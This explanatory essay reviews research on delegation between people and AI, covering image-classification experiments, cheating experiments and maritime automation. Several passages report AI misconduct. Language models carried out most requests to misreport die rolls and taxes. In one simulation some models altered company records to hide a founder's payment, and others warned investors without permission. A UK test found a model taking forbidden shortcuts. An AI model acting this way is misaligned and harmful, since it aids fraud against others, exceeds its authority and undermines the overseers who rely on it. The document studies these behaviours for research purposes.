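A bank can decide who handles each case without training a software manager. Whoever gets a case first keeps it if confident of the answer and otherwise passes it on. Passing on a case they would have got wrong cannot make the result worse, however weak the other party is. But the rule requires metaknowledge, which means knowing which cases one is likely to get right. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested the rule with people passing work to a machine and with a machine passing work to people.

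### The task and the four arrangements

Participants classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large database of labelled images. For each photograph, they chose among ten categories, such as breeds of dog, with 13 example pictures of each category. The machine was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier from 2016. It gives each category a score that can be read as the probability that the category is right.

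In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person received 50 cents, another 5 cents for every correct answer, and a dollar if they guessed their number of correct answers to within five. They earned an average of $4.45 for just under an hour.

One group of 149 people worked alone. A second group of 154 could press a button to delegate any image to the machine. They knew its overall accuracy but never saw its answers, which counted as their own for pay. The remaining 146 people also classified all 100 images. Afterwards the researchers calculated what would have happened if the machine had classified the images first, kept those on which its best score was at least 0.717, and passed the rest to one of these people. The researchers chose this threshold because it was the average accuracy of people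 working alone.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who may delegate to the machine | 74.0% |
| Machine alone | 77.0% |
| Machine, which may delegate to people | 87.0% |

The pair beat the machine alone only when the machine did the delegating. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the machine alone, so the gain did not come from a few talented participants. Any threshold between 0.65 and 0.81 gave more than 84 per cent accuracy, so the exact value did not matter much either. Perfect delegation, with every image going to whichever party had the right answer, would have reached 89.9 per cent, which is 12.9 points above the machine's own score. The machine's simple rule gained 10 of those points.

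### The rule on ten images

Passing images to a person can improve a machine's results even when the person is no more accurate than the machine. In a hypothetical example, each classifies seven out of ten images correctly, and the machine passes the person every image for which its confidence is below 0.70.

| Image | Machine's confidence | Machine's answer | Person's answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
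| 1 | 0.99 | Right | Right | Machine |
| 2 | 0.98 | Right | Right | Machine |
| 3 | 0.97 | Right | Wrong | Machine |
| 4 | 0.95 | Right | Right | Machine |
| 5 | 0.92 | Right | Wrong | Machine |
| 6 | 0.88 | Right | Right | Machine |
| 7 | 0.80 | Wrong | Right | Machine |
| 8 | 0.55 | Right | Wrong | Person |
| 9 | 0.40 | Wrong | Right | Person |
| 10 | 0.30 | Wrong | Right | Person |

Together they get eight right. The rule corrects the machine's errors on images 9 and 10, but it replaces the machine's right answer on image 8, which had a low score, with a wrong one. Image 7 stays wrong because the machine gave its wrong answer a high score. The rule can work even if the machine is inaccurate, as long as its scores are lower on the images it gets wrong.

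Now suppose the person goes first and decides which images to pass to the machine. If she knew which ones she would get wrong, she would pass on 3, 5 and 8, and the pair would get all ten right. Suppose instead that she feels sure about 3 and 5 but has doubts about 8 and 9. Giving the machine image 8 gains a point and giving it 9 loses one, so the pair gets seven right, the same as she would alone.

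### Poor metaknowledge or dislike of algorithms

People might delegate badly because they don't want to delegate. Earlier experiments found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. They might also lack a good strategy for delegating, or have one but misjudge which images they can classify correctly.

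To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image they rated below 4. In a third group, the software delegated those images automatically.

Advice raised the share of delegated images from 13.1 to 34.2 per cent, and automatic delegation raised it to 33.5 per cent. If dislike of the machine had been holding people back, automatic delegation should have raised the share much more than advice did. In all three groups, people delegated more often when they felt less certain, so they were acting sensibly on what they believed.

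The main weakness was in how people judged the difficulty of the images. Their average certainty followed difficulty closely on the 59 images that at least 70 per cent of unaided people classified correctly. On the 41 harder images, neither certainty nor the delegation rate was related to difficulty. Accuracy therefore rose much less than delegation did, from 74.8 per cent without advice to 76.7 per cent with advice and 77.5 per cent with automatic delegation. Only automatic delegation was a statistically significant improvement on having no advice, and neither the advice group nor the automatic delegation group differed significantly from the machine alone.

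This is good evidence against algorithm aversion as the main cause, though it does not rule out some reluctance. The third group reported more certainty than the difficulty of the images seemed to justify, and the researchers suspect that some people did so to stop the software from taking images away from them.

The certainty ratings were also informative. When people in the first group kept an image, they were right 43 per cent of the time at certainty 1 and 87 per cent at certainty 4. If people in the third group were also 87 per cent accurate on the images they kept, the overall accuracy of 77.5 per cent implies that the machine was right on only about 59 per cent of the images it received, well below its usual 77. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that people often had doubts about images that were hard for the machine too. Both better metaknowledge and knowing where the machine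 was weak would have helped them.

### Whether people gained anything, and whether feedback helped

The published article concludes that people did not benefit from delegating, because the 2.4-point gain in the first experiment could have been due to chance. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version, includes an experiment with 604 people that the published article leaves out. Only some of them could delegate during the second half of the task, and having the option raised accuracy by 5.4 points, a clearly significant gain. In a 2021 experiment with blurrier images, the option raised accuracy from 48.1 to 51.2 per cent, which was close to significant. Accuracy rose in all three experiments, so people probably do gain a little from being able to delegate, but they did not clearly beat the machine working alone in any of them.

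Feedback did not remedy poor metaknowledge in either of two experiments. In the 604-person experiment, half the participants learned after each of the first 50 images whether they were right. They then delegated no more often and no better than the others. In 2021 the researchers showed 141 people their own answer, the machine's answer and the correct one after every image. Accuracy was 54.4 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for people without feedback. Scores in 2021 were generally low, which the researchers attribute to careless work during the pandemic. An hour of feedback on photographs may be too little. Fügener and colleagues suggest that long-term debriefing, like that given to airline pilots, might do more, but they also cite research in which training and experience barely improved metaknowledge.

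### When people receive the machine's leftovers

In the best arrangement, where a machine passes images to people, the delegation was simulated. Participants classified the whole set of images without knowing that the researchers would later use only some of their answers. People who know that a machine is choosing their work might try harder, or resent it.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 196 people. Their machine used earlier human answers to estimate how likely a person was to classify each image correctly, and passed on an image when that estimate was higher than its own confidence. One group received these images and knew the machine had passed them on, another received them without being told, and a third classified a random selection. People and machine together again did better than either alone. People were also more accurate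 and more satisfied with the delegated images than with the random ones, and knowing about the delegation made no difference to either result.

The improvement in satisfaction makes sense because the machine was selecting images that people are good at identifying. The 2018 rule was based only on the machine's confidence, so it could give people images that nobody could identify. A bank that used the 2018 rule might keep giving its officers files that are hard for everyone.

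### Automating some images and advising on others

Instead of passing an image on, the machine can show a person its answer and let her decide. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) asked in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* when this form of augmentation works better than automation. Their answer depends on two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity means that people are better at some images and the machine at others. Within-task complementarity means that a person who sees the machine's answer to an image can tell whether to follow it.

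Let a be the machine's accuracy and h the person's accuracy alone. When she would have been wrong and the machine is right, she adopts its answer with probability r. When she would have been right and the machine is wrong, she adopts its answer with probability s. Automation is more accurate than augmentation if

[a/(1 − a)] / [h/(1 − h)] > (1 − s)/(1 − r)

The left side measures how much better the machine is, and the right side measures how well the person tells good advice from bad. With the accuracies from 2018, a = 0.77 and h = 0.717, the left side is about 1.32. If the person adopts 60 per cent of the useful advice and 30 per cent of the harmful advice, the right side is 1.75, so the machine should advise her rather than work alone, and accuracy rises to about 80 per cent. If she adopts useful and harmful advice equally often, the right side is 1 and the machine should work alone. This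 condition is closely related to the one for a useful human check.

To try the theory on data, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta used an experiment from August 2019 with 458 people, the same kind of task and the same classifier. Of these people, 146 worked alone, 160 saw the machine's answer, and 152 saw its answer and its confidence. The researchers fitted straight lines relating accuracy to the machine's confidence, c:

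one person alone: 0.44 + 0.31c

one person with advice: 0.24 + 0.74c

If c is also the machine's own expected accuracy, these lines divide the images into three groups. Below a confidence of about 0.47, a person working alone is most accurate. Between 0.47 and 0.92, a person with the machine's advice is most accurate, and above 0.92, the machine alone is. Advice can make people less accurate on the hardest images. At a confidence of 0.3, a person should be right 53 per cent of the time alone, but only 46 per cent of the time after seeing the machine's answer.

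Automation also frees people to work on other images. The researchers simulated a staff large enough for one human judgement per image. The best plan gave the 64 easiest images to the machine, the next 16 to one person each with advice, and each of the 20 hardest to four or five people without advice. This plan raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points compared with one unaided person per image, while full automation raised it by 8.9 points and advice on every image by 11.7. The researchers attribute 16.9 of the 19.5 points to substituting the machine for people, 3.0 to moving the freed people to other images, and −0.4 to advice.

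The mixture does not always beat full automation. In a part of the data with little between-task complementarity, it gained 9.1 points and full automation gained 9.4. Where the machine was clearly superior, the gains were 25.6 and 25.9 points. All these results come from recombining people's recorded answers, and nobody has shown that a team working this way would do as well.

Showing people the machine's confidence made almost no difference. They followed less of its bad advice, but also slightly less of its good advice. A confidence score can therefore be very useful for deciding who classifies an image, even if showing it to the person doing the classifying barely helps.

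### Telling people about the data and the machine

In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues tested whether better information helps people delegate. They asked 240 Americans to judge whether each of 12 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. Before judging anyone, participants decided which cases to delegate to a machine, and they earned a bonus for each good choice.

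A control group received no extra information. A second group could see how income varied with each attribute, for example what share of people in an occupation earned more than $50,000. A third could see how accurate the machine was for different values of each attribute, and a fourth could see both. The team's accuracy exceeded the control group's by 1.7 points with information about the data, 2.5 points with information about the machine, and 7.2 points with both. Only the 7.2-point difference was statistically significant.

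The fourth group, which had both kinds of information, seems to have achieved this gain by choosing better cases to delegate. Delegating more could also have produced it, since the machine was better than the participants on average, but people who learned only about the machine delegated slightly more than the fourth group and gained much less. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that choosing well requires comparing oneself with the machine, and each kind of information helps with only one side of the comparison. This fits the estimate from the photographs, where people seemed to pass on many images that were hard for the machine too.

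The result is encouraging because it shows that people can improve at delegating within a single session. But those who had both kinds of information reported a higher mental load, and participants handled just 12 cases and had to spend at least ten seconds on each. An officer with two hundred files a day might stop opening the charts by the second week.

### From photographs to a loan department

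All these tasks are short, the researchers already know the answers, and a mistake costs a participant a few cents at most. A loan department's decisions differ on all three points, and the machine's advantage as a delegator may be smaller there.

The classifier worked under nearly ideal conditions because the photographs came from the database on which its builders had trained it. Its average confidence of 0.769 closely matched its accuracy, 77 of the 100 images. A bank's applicants, by contrast, change from year to year, and the bank has to wait for repayments to find out whether its model's confidence is still justified. Delegation still helped in the low-resolution experiment. Blurring the images cut the machine's accuracy from 77 to 54 per cent, but letting it delegate when its confidence was below 0.5 brought the pair to about 63 per cent. Blur is a fairly mild change, though. With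 a new kind of borrower, a model's predictions may be wrong while its confidence stays as high as before, and then it will never pass those files on.

As with a human check, a bank would also have to allow for some errors costing more than others, by raising the threshold for large loans. An hour-long experiment cannot show how a year of seeing only difficult files would affect the officer. Cancer screening programmes that sort scans by risk score provide a better test, because the stakes are real and the work goes on for years.

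The finding that people have poor metaknowledge probably generalises better than the finding about machines, because it doesn't depend on a classifier from 2016. However, a loan officer who has specialised for years may know her limits better than an online worker classifying pictures of dogs.

### Language models as delegators

Many people now delegate to language models, which produce text rather than scoring a fixed list of categories. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether such models can apply the same rule. The models could answer each difficult science or general-knowledge question themselves or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results they had seen. Ackerman then checked whether they tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in a separate test.

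After Ackerman removed the influence of visible clues such as topic and question length, the correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models generally did better, and the newest dated from August 2025, so current ones may do better still. The models' choices correlated more strongly with the probabilities they had assigned to the possible answers, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. But those probabilities were a moderate to poor guide to which answers were right, so a threshold rule based on them would probably work less well than it did for photographs. Some models also rarely passed a question to the teammate, even when the teammate had answered everything correctly. Ackerman thinks this may result from their later training. Fügener and colleagues looked for similar reluctance among human users and mostly did not find it.

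Systems that combine several language models can do better. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), software agents delegated 10.5 per cent of easy tasks and 41.5 per cent of hard ones, and 83.5 per cent of the delegated tasks went to a more accurate agent. The agents delegated only to each other, so the result does not show that a model can tell when a person would do better.

People's role in delegating has become harder to define. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that users of generative AI have to monitor themselves and judge their own confidence when they decide what to delegate and when they evaluate the results. As systems take on longer tasks, users have fewer opportunities to step in, and more depends on their first instructions and final checks. Participants in the 2018 experiment could judge how sure they were of their own answer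 about a photograph, but someone who asks a language model for a forty-page market analysis has no answer of her own to judge.

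## Cheating experiments: how delegation changes responsibility

The photograph experiments paid people for right answers, so nobody had a reason to want a wrong one. In many jobs, people do have a reason to want one. A loan officer on commission earns more when a doubtful application is approved, and she might prefer to have software overstate the applicant's income rather than do it herself. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on what people ask of a machine when a false report pays better than a true one, and whether the machine complies.

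### Rules, data or a goal

In the die-roll task, participants saw the result of each roll and reported it, earning as many US cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

The first study assigned 597 people at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a machine to do it:

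- With explicit rules, participants stated what the machine should report for each face of the die. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6".
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The reports in one set were honest, in another sometimes too high, and in the third always six.
- With a general goal, they turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

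The second study, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups report for themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, whichever form of instruction they had. The table includes only those who delegated and the people who had no machine.

| Who reported, and how | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152 | 205 | about 95% |
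| A machine with explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| A machine with chosen training data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| A machine with a general goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

The money at stake was nearly the same in every group, so it cannot explain the differences. Köbis and colleagues explain them by moral cost, the discomfort of looking dishonest to oneself or to others. On this account, a person cheats when the extra money is worth more to her than the discomfort. A rule that turns ones into sixes makes her intention clear. Turning the dial towards profit earns her the same money without requiring her to name a false number, and she can tell herself that she only asked for a good result. She probably knew what to expect, though. When the researchers asked a separate group to predict how a machine would behave after training on each set of data, the most common predictions were correct.

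Participants weren't setting the dial at random, although the 15 per cent honesty figure is close to the 14 per cent that random choice would give, since only one of the seven settings counted as honest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated to the full extent, whereas a random choice among the six dishonest settings would give one in six. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

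The drop from 95 to 75 per cent with explicit rules is harder to explain, and the researchers had not predicted it. They expected that spelling out a lie for a machine would feel about as bad as telling it. One possible reason for the drop is that a person who reports her own rolls has to lie again on each of the eight rolls below six, whereas a person who delegates sets the rules once.

Neither study tested the dial with human delegates. Managers have long given their staff sales targets without asking how they meet them, so much of the effect may come from vague instructions and would appear with people too. The studies do show that the way a person instructs a machine changes what she asks for, so it belongs in the description of a configuration. Explicit rules produced the least cheating of the three methods, which is awkward for a bank because organisations adopt learning machines largely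 for tasks whose rules they cannot write down.

### Open requests to cheat

People can instruct a language model in ordinary words, as they would a person. In a third study, 390 people wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot, and some hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes from one participant's instruction: "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

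About 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, judging by what the writers later said they had wanted. Outside raters put the share at 40 per cent. Both figures are far below the 85 per cent or so with the dial, even though free text also leaves room for vagueness. This may be because the dial offers a ready-made vague request, while writers have to compose their own. People did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human.

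Human agents, however, carried out only 42 per cent of the requests for full cheating, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. Both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. The researchers recruited 975 people as agents, without telling them whether the writer had meant a person or a machine to read the instructions. These people could lose money by refusing to cheat. Each handled four instructions, one of which was drawn at random for payment, and earned five cents for every report on it that matched the writer's wishes. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an agent who reported honestly for someone wanting ten sixes gave up 40 of a possible 50 cents if that instruction was drawn.

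A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. Human agents carried out 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent. This time, people did request slightly more cheating from the machine. On average they wanted it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, compared with 85.0 per cent for a human agent.

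Machines can therefore increase cheating even if people's requests stay the same. In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 people, or about 14 in 100, wanted the machine to cheat fully. At the measured rates, GPT-4 would carry out 13 of those 14 requests and human agents about six. A bank that replaces its clerks with software loses the clerks' refusals, which may have prevented a good deal of fraud without appearing in any written procedure.

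People can also delegate by choosing an agent based on its record. In a supplementary study, participants saw how agents had reported past rolls and preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Safeguards

Köbis and colleagues next tested whether a short message could stop the cheating. They gave the 55 requests to GPT-4 and three other language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. With no added message, Llama complied with 79 per cent of the requests, and the other three models each complied with 98 per cent.

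The researchers wrote three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt, which comes from whoever sets up the model and which users don't see, or at the end of the user's own instruction.

The ban at the end of the user's instruction worked best. Of the six combinations, only this one stopped cheating from being the most common response in all four models. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating under any of the six, and the researchers do not know why the newer models were harder to influence. The same ban did best in the tax study, though other messages at the end of the user's instruction also produced mostly honest returns, except from Llama. A reminder in the system prompt that misreporting income is dishonest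 made no significant difference.

A person who wants to cheat will not add such a ban herself. A company that runs the software could append one automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to anticipate each kind of cheating. The general reminder would cover unforeseen cases, but three of the four models mostly kept cheating despite it in the die-roll task.

The researchers also suggest measures aimed at the person giving the instructions. After trying the task both ways, 74 per cent of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, so letting people do so might prevent some dishonest delegation. Organisations could also avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret an instruction. The first two studies support the second suggestion better, since many people who could have reported for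 themselves still delegated and cheated.

### Blame for a machine's mistake

People might also delegate to a machine because they expect less blame if something goes wrong. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether they would be right. In 2019, 149 people at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles in up to five minutes. Each then decided whether to use their own answers or a delegate's, and one of the chosen answers, picked at random, determined whether another participant received a bonus.

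The delegate was another participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make errors as often as the people in the room, and showed everyone a chart of how their possible delegates had performed. Both kinds of delegate were equally accurate, so any difference in how people chose or assigned blame had to come from whether the delegate was a person or an algorithm.

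The participants whose pay depended on the answer could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros. They set an amount for each possible case before learning what had happened.

| Kind of delegate and outcome | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, right answer | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.720 |
| Algorithm, right answer | 23.78 | 27.00 | 0.106 |
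| Human, wrong answer | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Algorithm, wrong answer | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |

Even failures earned a reward on average, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. People whose algorithm gave a wrong answer received 4.43 units more than people who gave a wrong answer themselves, a difference of about 44 cents. When the delegate was a human, the difference was only 0.97 units, which could easily be due to chance.

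This evidence is weaker than it looks. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with not delegating within each group, but the claim that a machine gives better cover than a person depends on the difference between 4.43 and 0.97, and they report no test of that difference. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could well have produced it. The one significant result also came from a set of four tests, which raises the chance that it is a false positive.

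Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had made many errors themselves, and did not seem to be trying to avoid blame. Of those with an algorithm available, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent of those with a human delegate, a difference that was also not significant. Feier and colleagues warn that this behaviour could change once the leniency becomes widely known.

The other research they review is mixed. People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and they find less fault with someone who monitors an AI system than with someone who works alone. Another experiment found no significant difference in feelings of guilt between teams of people and teams that included a machine. Earlier experiments found that delegating to another person can shift blame, even if that person has no real power, but this did not happen in the human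 group here. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has argued that human operators can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for accidents they could not control.

### Is there a gap in responsibility?

Who caused an outcome, whom people blame for it and who should be held responsible for it are separate questions. In the puzzle experiment, both the algorithm's wrong answer and the choice to use the algorithm caused the loss, at least when the delegator's own answer was right. The rewards measured blame. Whether the delegator should be held responsible depends on how well she chose with what she knew. Somebody who expected to do worse than average was right to delegate, and since both kinds of delegate were equally accurate, those who used the algorithm had taken no more care than those who used a person. Their behaviour therefore did not justify the extra leniency towards them, if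 it is real.

Some people argue that nobody may be responsible when a learning machine causes harm. They reason that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The builders of a learning machine often cannot explain its responses even afterwards, and users understand them even less. The machine cannot be held responsible either.

The philosopher John Danaher described a related problem he called the retribution gap. As Feier and colleagues summarise his view, people who suffer harm look for a culprit to punish, but there may be no suitable culprit when a robot did the harm. They may then punish the wrong person, and Danaher thinks this could also threaten the rule of law. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed the passengers, who had no connection with the accident. Another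 philosopher, Steven Kraaijeveld, replies that wanting retribution cannot justify it when the thing that caused the harm is not a proper target of blame, and that people should learn to control the desire.

The main reply to the broader argument is that the people who choose a system's configuration remain accountable for what it does. In 2017 the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt and fares rose at its rival Lufthansa, which blamed the increase on its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) opened an earlier version of their article with this remark.

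There are good reasons to agree with him. To be answerable for a harm, a person needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the exact case. A bank cannot foresee each mistaken refusal, but it knows that a model fitted to old loans will wrongly refuse some applicants, and it decides what data to use, where to set the threshold and whether anyone reviews the results. A participant who set the dial to "maximize profit" did not know which rolls the machine would misreport, but had good reason to expect that it would misreport some.

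The reply is less convincing when a machine does something nobody wanted. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, GPT-5.5 took forbidden shortcuts in 11.4 per cent of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The first company to suffer from such behaviour might fairly say it had no warning, but that excuse is much weaker for everyone else once the results are public.

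In practice, several parties usually choose a configuration together, which makes responsibility harder to assign. A vendor builds the bank's model, managers set the threshold, and a loan officer signs files she has no time to read, so she has formal authority but little real authority. Blaming her would put the responsibility on the person with the least control over the arrangement. Feier and colleagues favour rules that hold companies, and ultimately individuals, liable for the harm their systems do. Such rules would work better if they held liable whoever controlled the configuration, including the machine's goal, rather than whoever signed the files.

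### Newer models and larger stakes

Köbis and colleagues tested language models released in 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the same tests on current ones. The nearest evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published and which covers its own models among others. In one of the simulations, the founder of a failing company asks a software agent to tidy up his files. One line in the files records a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, who says the line is outdated and might confuse people.

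The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 13 recent models and counted the runs in which the model altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. The counts ranged from 0 to 20. Six models did it in more than half of their runs, and five did it in three runs or fewer. In some runs, a model instead overstepped by warning the investors without permission.

The researchers designed the scenario to find failures and adjusted it while testing it on particular models, so these figures are not a ranking. The founder also disguises his request, so a model might comply because it misses the fraud, whereas the die-roll requests were often quite open. The results do show that some recent models will still help a dishonest user, and that models differ in how likely they are to do so. An organisation would have to test the model it plans to use, with the instructions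 its staff are likely to give.

The effect of larger stakes is less certain. Cheating on the die earned at most 25 cents and carried no risk of a penalty. Behaviour in the task predicts fare dodging and deceptive sales practices, and laboratory tax games match real tax behaviour fairly well, but that research concerns people acting for themselves. It cannot show that a vague goal would have the same effect on a manager who could gain a large bonus or lose her job. Larger sums increase the temptation, but written instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a private conversation with a colleague.

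Some real cases resemble the experiments. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the supplier over the software in 2024 for alleged price-fixing. Landlords who used it could pursue higher rents without proposing an agreement to anyone. But a lawsuit has no control group, so it cannot show what the same landlords would have charged if they had set the rents themselves.

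## Ships, ferries and trains: how jobs changed after automation

Most studies of how automation changes a job have no control group, but researchers who study people at work can see how a job changes once people have worked with a machine for a while. They found very different changes in three parts of the transport industry. At a firm in maritime trade, people took on new expert work to improve an algorithm. Navigators on automated ferries said their job had shrunk to starting the system and stopping it when something went wrong. British train drivers needed great stamina to work with semi-automated trains, and tried to perform like the robots that managers said would soon replace them.

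### A trading firm that kept rearranging the work

*Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) reports a two-year study of a firm in international maritime trade that had introduced an algorithm for data analysis and prediction. Over time, the firm divided the work between people and the algorithm in several ways, and the arrangements that emerged required new roles and used existing expertise differently. The firm kept a "human in the loop", meaning that an automated process depends on people for some of its input, checking or correction.

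Grønsund and Aanestad distinguish two kinds of human work in this loop, auditing and altering. Auditing means making a trusted record of what happened, often called the ground truth, and comparing the algorithm's output with that record. Altering means changing the algorithm or the way the firm collects its data.

In an invented example, an algorithm predicts where each oil tanker will unload. An analyst checks its predictions for 200 past voyages against port records and finds that 164, or 82 per cent, were right. In 24 of the 36 errors, the algorithm mistook a brief refuelling stop for an arrival. The firm could make the algorithm ignore stops of under twelve hours, or buy data on how deep each ship sits in the water, which would show whether it had unloaded. Correcting all 24 errors without causing new ones would raise accuracy to 94 per cent. The analyst would then have to audit a fresh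 set of voyages, because a rule written to fix these 200 might do worse on others.

Nobody could tell a good alteration from a bad one without the audit, and an analyst with no right to alter anything could only list problems. Auditing and altering both require somebody who knows the trade, since a programmer might not think of refuelling stops. This may be why the staff's expertise stayed useful after the algorithm was introduced.

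Grønsund and Aanestad treat the algorithm as a case of artificial intelligence, but people made the alterations they describe. So the firm learned, however much the algorithm learned by itself. The two kinds of work correspond roughly to the monitoring and cultivating that Lyytinen and colleagues think a metahuman system needs.

New roles may not improve everybody's job, since a firm that redistributes expertise may give some people interesting work that others lose. The arrangement may also be temporary, because in Aghion and Tirole's model people check less as their delegate gets better. Grønsund and Aanestad, however, give a reason to expect it to last. They consider the human loop strategically important because it helps keep the algorithm in line with the organisation's requirements and with changes in its environment. A two-year study of one firm cannot show whether managers will keep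 paying for audits once the algorithm has been right for a long time.

### Ferries and the backup captain

A ferry navigator has to check the machine's work while the ship is moving, whereas the analyst in the example can check a prediction weeks later.

Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *From captain to button-presser*, interviewed five operators of ferries that had recently received automated navigation technology. The technology controlled navigation tasks while the operators managed it and stayed ready to take over, an arrangement that was meant to improve both performance and safety. The operators said they had become backups who pressed a button to start the system and intervened when things went wrong. Veitch and colleagues link this change to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and worse relations within the organisation, all of which work against these gains.

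An example with invented numbers shows how navigators could lose skill. A navigator who docks by hand ten times a shift gets plenty of practice. If a system takes over the docking and needs her help once in 200 attempts, she docks by hand once every 20 shifts. If an upgrade reduces this to once in 2,000, she does it once every 200 shifts, or about once a year. Conditions will probably be difficult when she does, with high wind or a broken sensor, because the system handles the ordinary dockings. An extract in the online bibliography For Work / Against Work makes the general point that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy ones. Operators lose manual skill and also lose track of what the system is doing.

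The five operators' impressions are weaker evidence of lost skill than the measurements researchers have since made among doctors in cancer screening. The case may also have limited relevance to learning machines in particular. Veitch and colleagues call the technology AI, but a system with fixed control rules could have had all of these effects, because they came from how seldom the navigator steered.

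Five people is a very small sample, but a larger project also provides evidence about automation at sea. *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes how researchers spent nine days on highly automated ferries, interviewed 31 seafarers and analysed written comments from 1,009 bridge officers. It warns, among other things, that crews who trust automation too much may use it too much, and gives the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example.

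*On Your Watch* traces the events that led to that grounding and argues that automation changes the task it was supposed to support, creating new ways to make errors and delaying both their consequences and the chance to notice them. A navigator who steers badly by hand will usually see the ship turn the wrong way, but one who supervises an automatic system that has the wrong position may see a steady course and a normal display until the ship is close to the rocks.

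### Designers and navigators describe different jobs

Designers of such systems also expect a person to take over when necessary, but they have a different idea of what taking over involves. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, interviewed nine designers and five navigators from two partly automated ferries, and observed the work aboard one of the ferries. (This study and the button-presser study share several authors, and the five navigators may be the same people, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.)

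The designers placed the navigator "in the loop" of a larger control system, but the navigators saw themselves as backup and said they took control from the automation ad hoc. The designers gave little weight to the navigators' on-the-spot skills and rules of thumb, except in the most controlled takeovers.

A designer's diagram of a ferry with a human in the loop might show the system detecting a fault, sounding an alarm and passing control to the navigator. The navigator might also take over before any alarm, because she sees a kayaker hesitate near the ferry's path and has seen visitors panic there before. That takeover has a human in the loop too, but the diagram doesn't show it.

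The difference matters because designers decide what the navigator can see. If they expect her to wait for an alarm, they have little reason to show her which objects the system has detected or what it will do next. She then cannot tell whether it has noticed the kayaker, so her safest response may be to take over more often than necessary. Veitch and colleagues recommend making the system's computations more visible and adding social cues that fit how people work together on board. Both ideas are sensible but need testing, because in the photograph experiments, showing people how confident the machine was barely improved their answers.

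Mariners were filling gaps like this before the automated ferries. *The technology is great when it works*, which draws on visits to 15 passenger and cargo ships over four years, calls this "integration work". Mariners had to reconcile information from different sources, and to reconcile rules with practice and their own work with the machine's. They did most of this themselves because the machines could not communicate in ways the mariners found useful. A description of a configuration that lists only who steers and who may override would omit this work.

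### Train drivers and the robots that had not arrived

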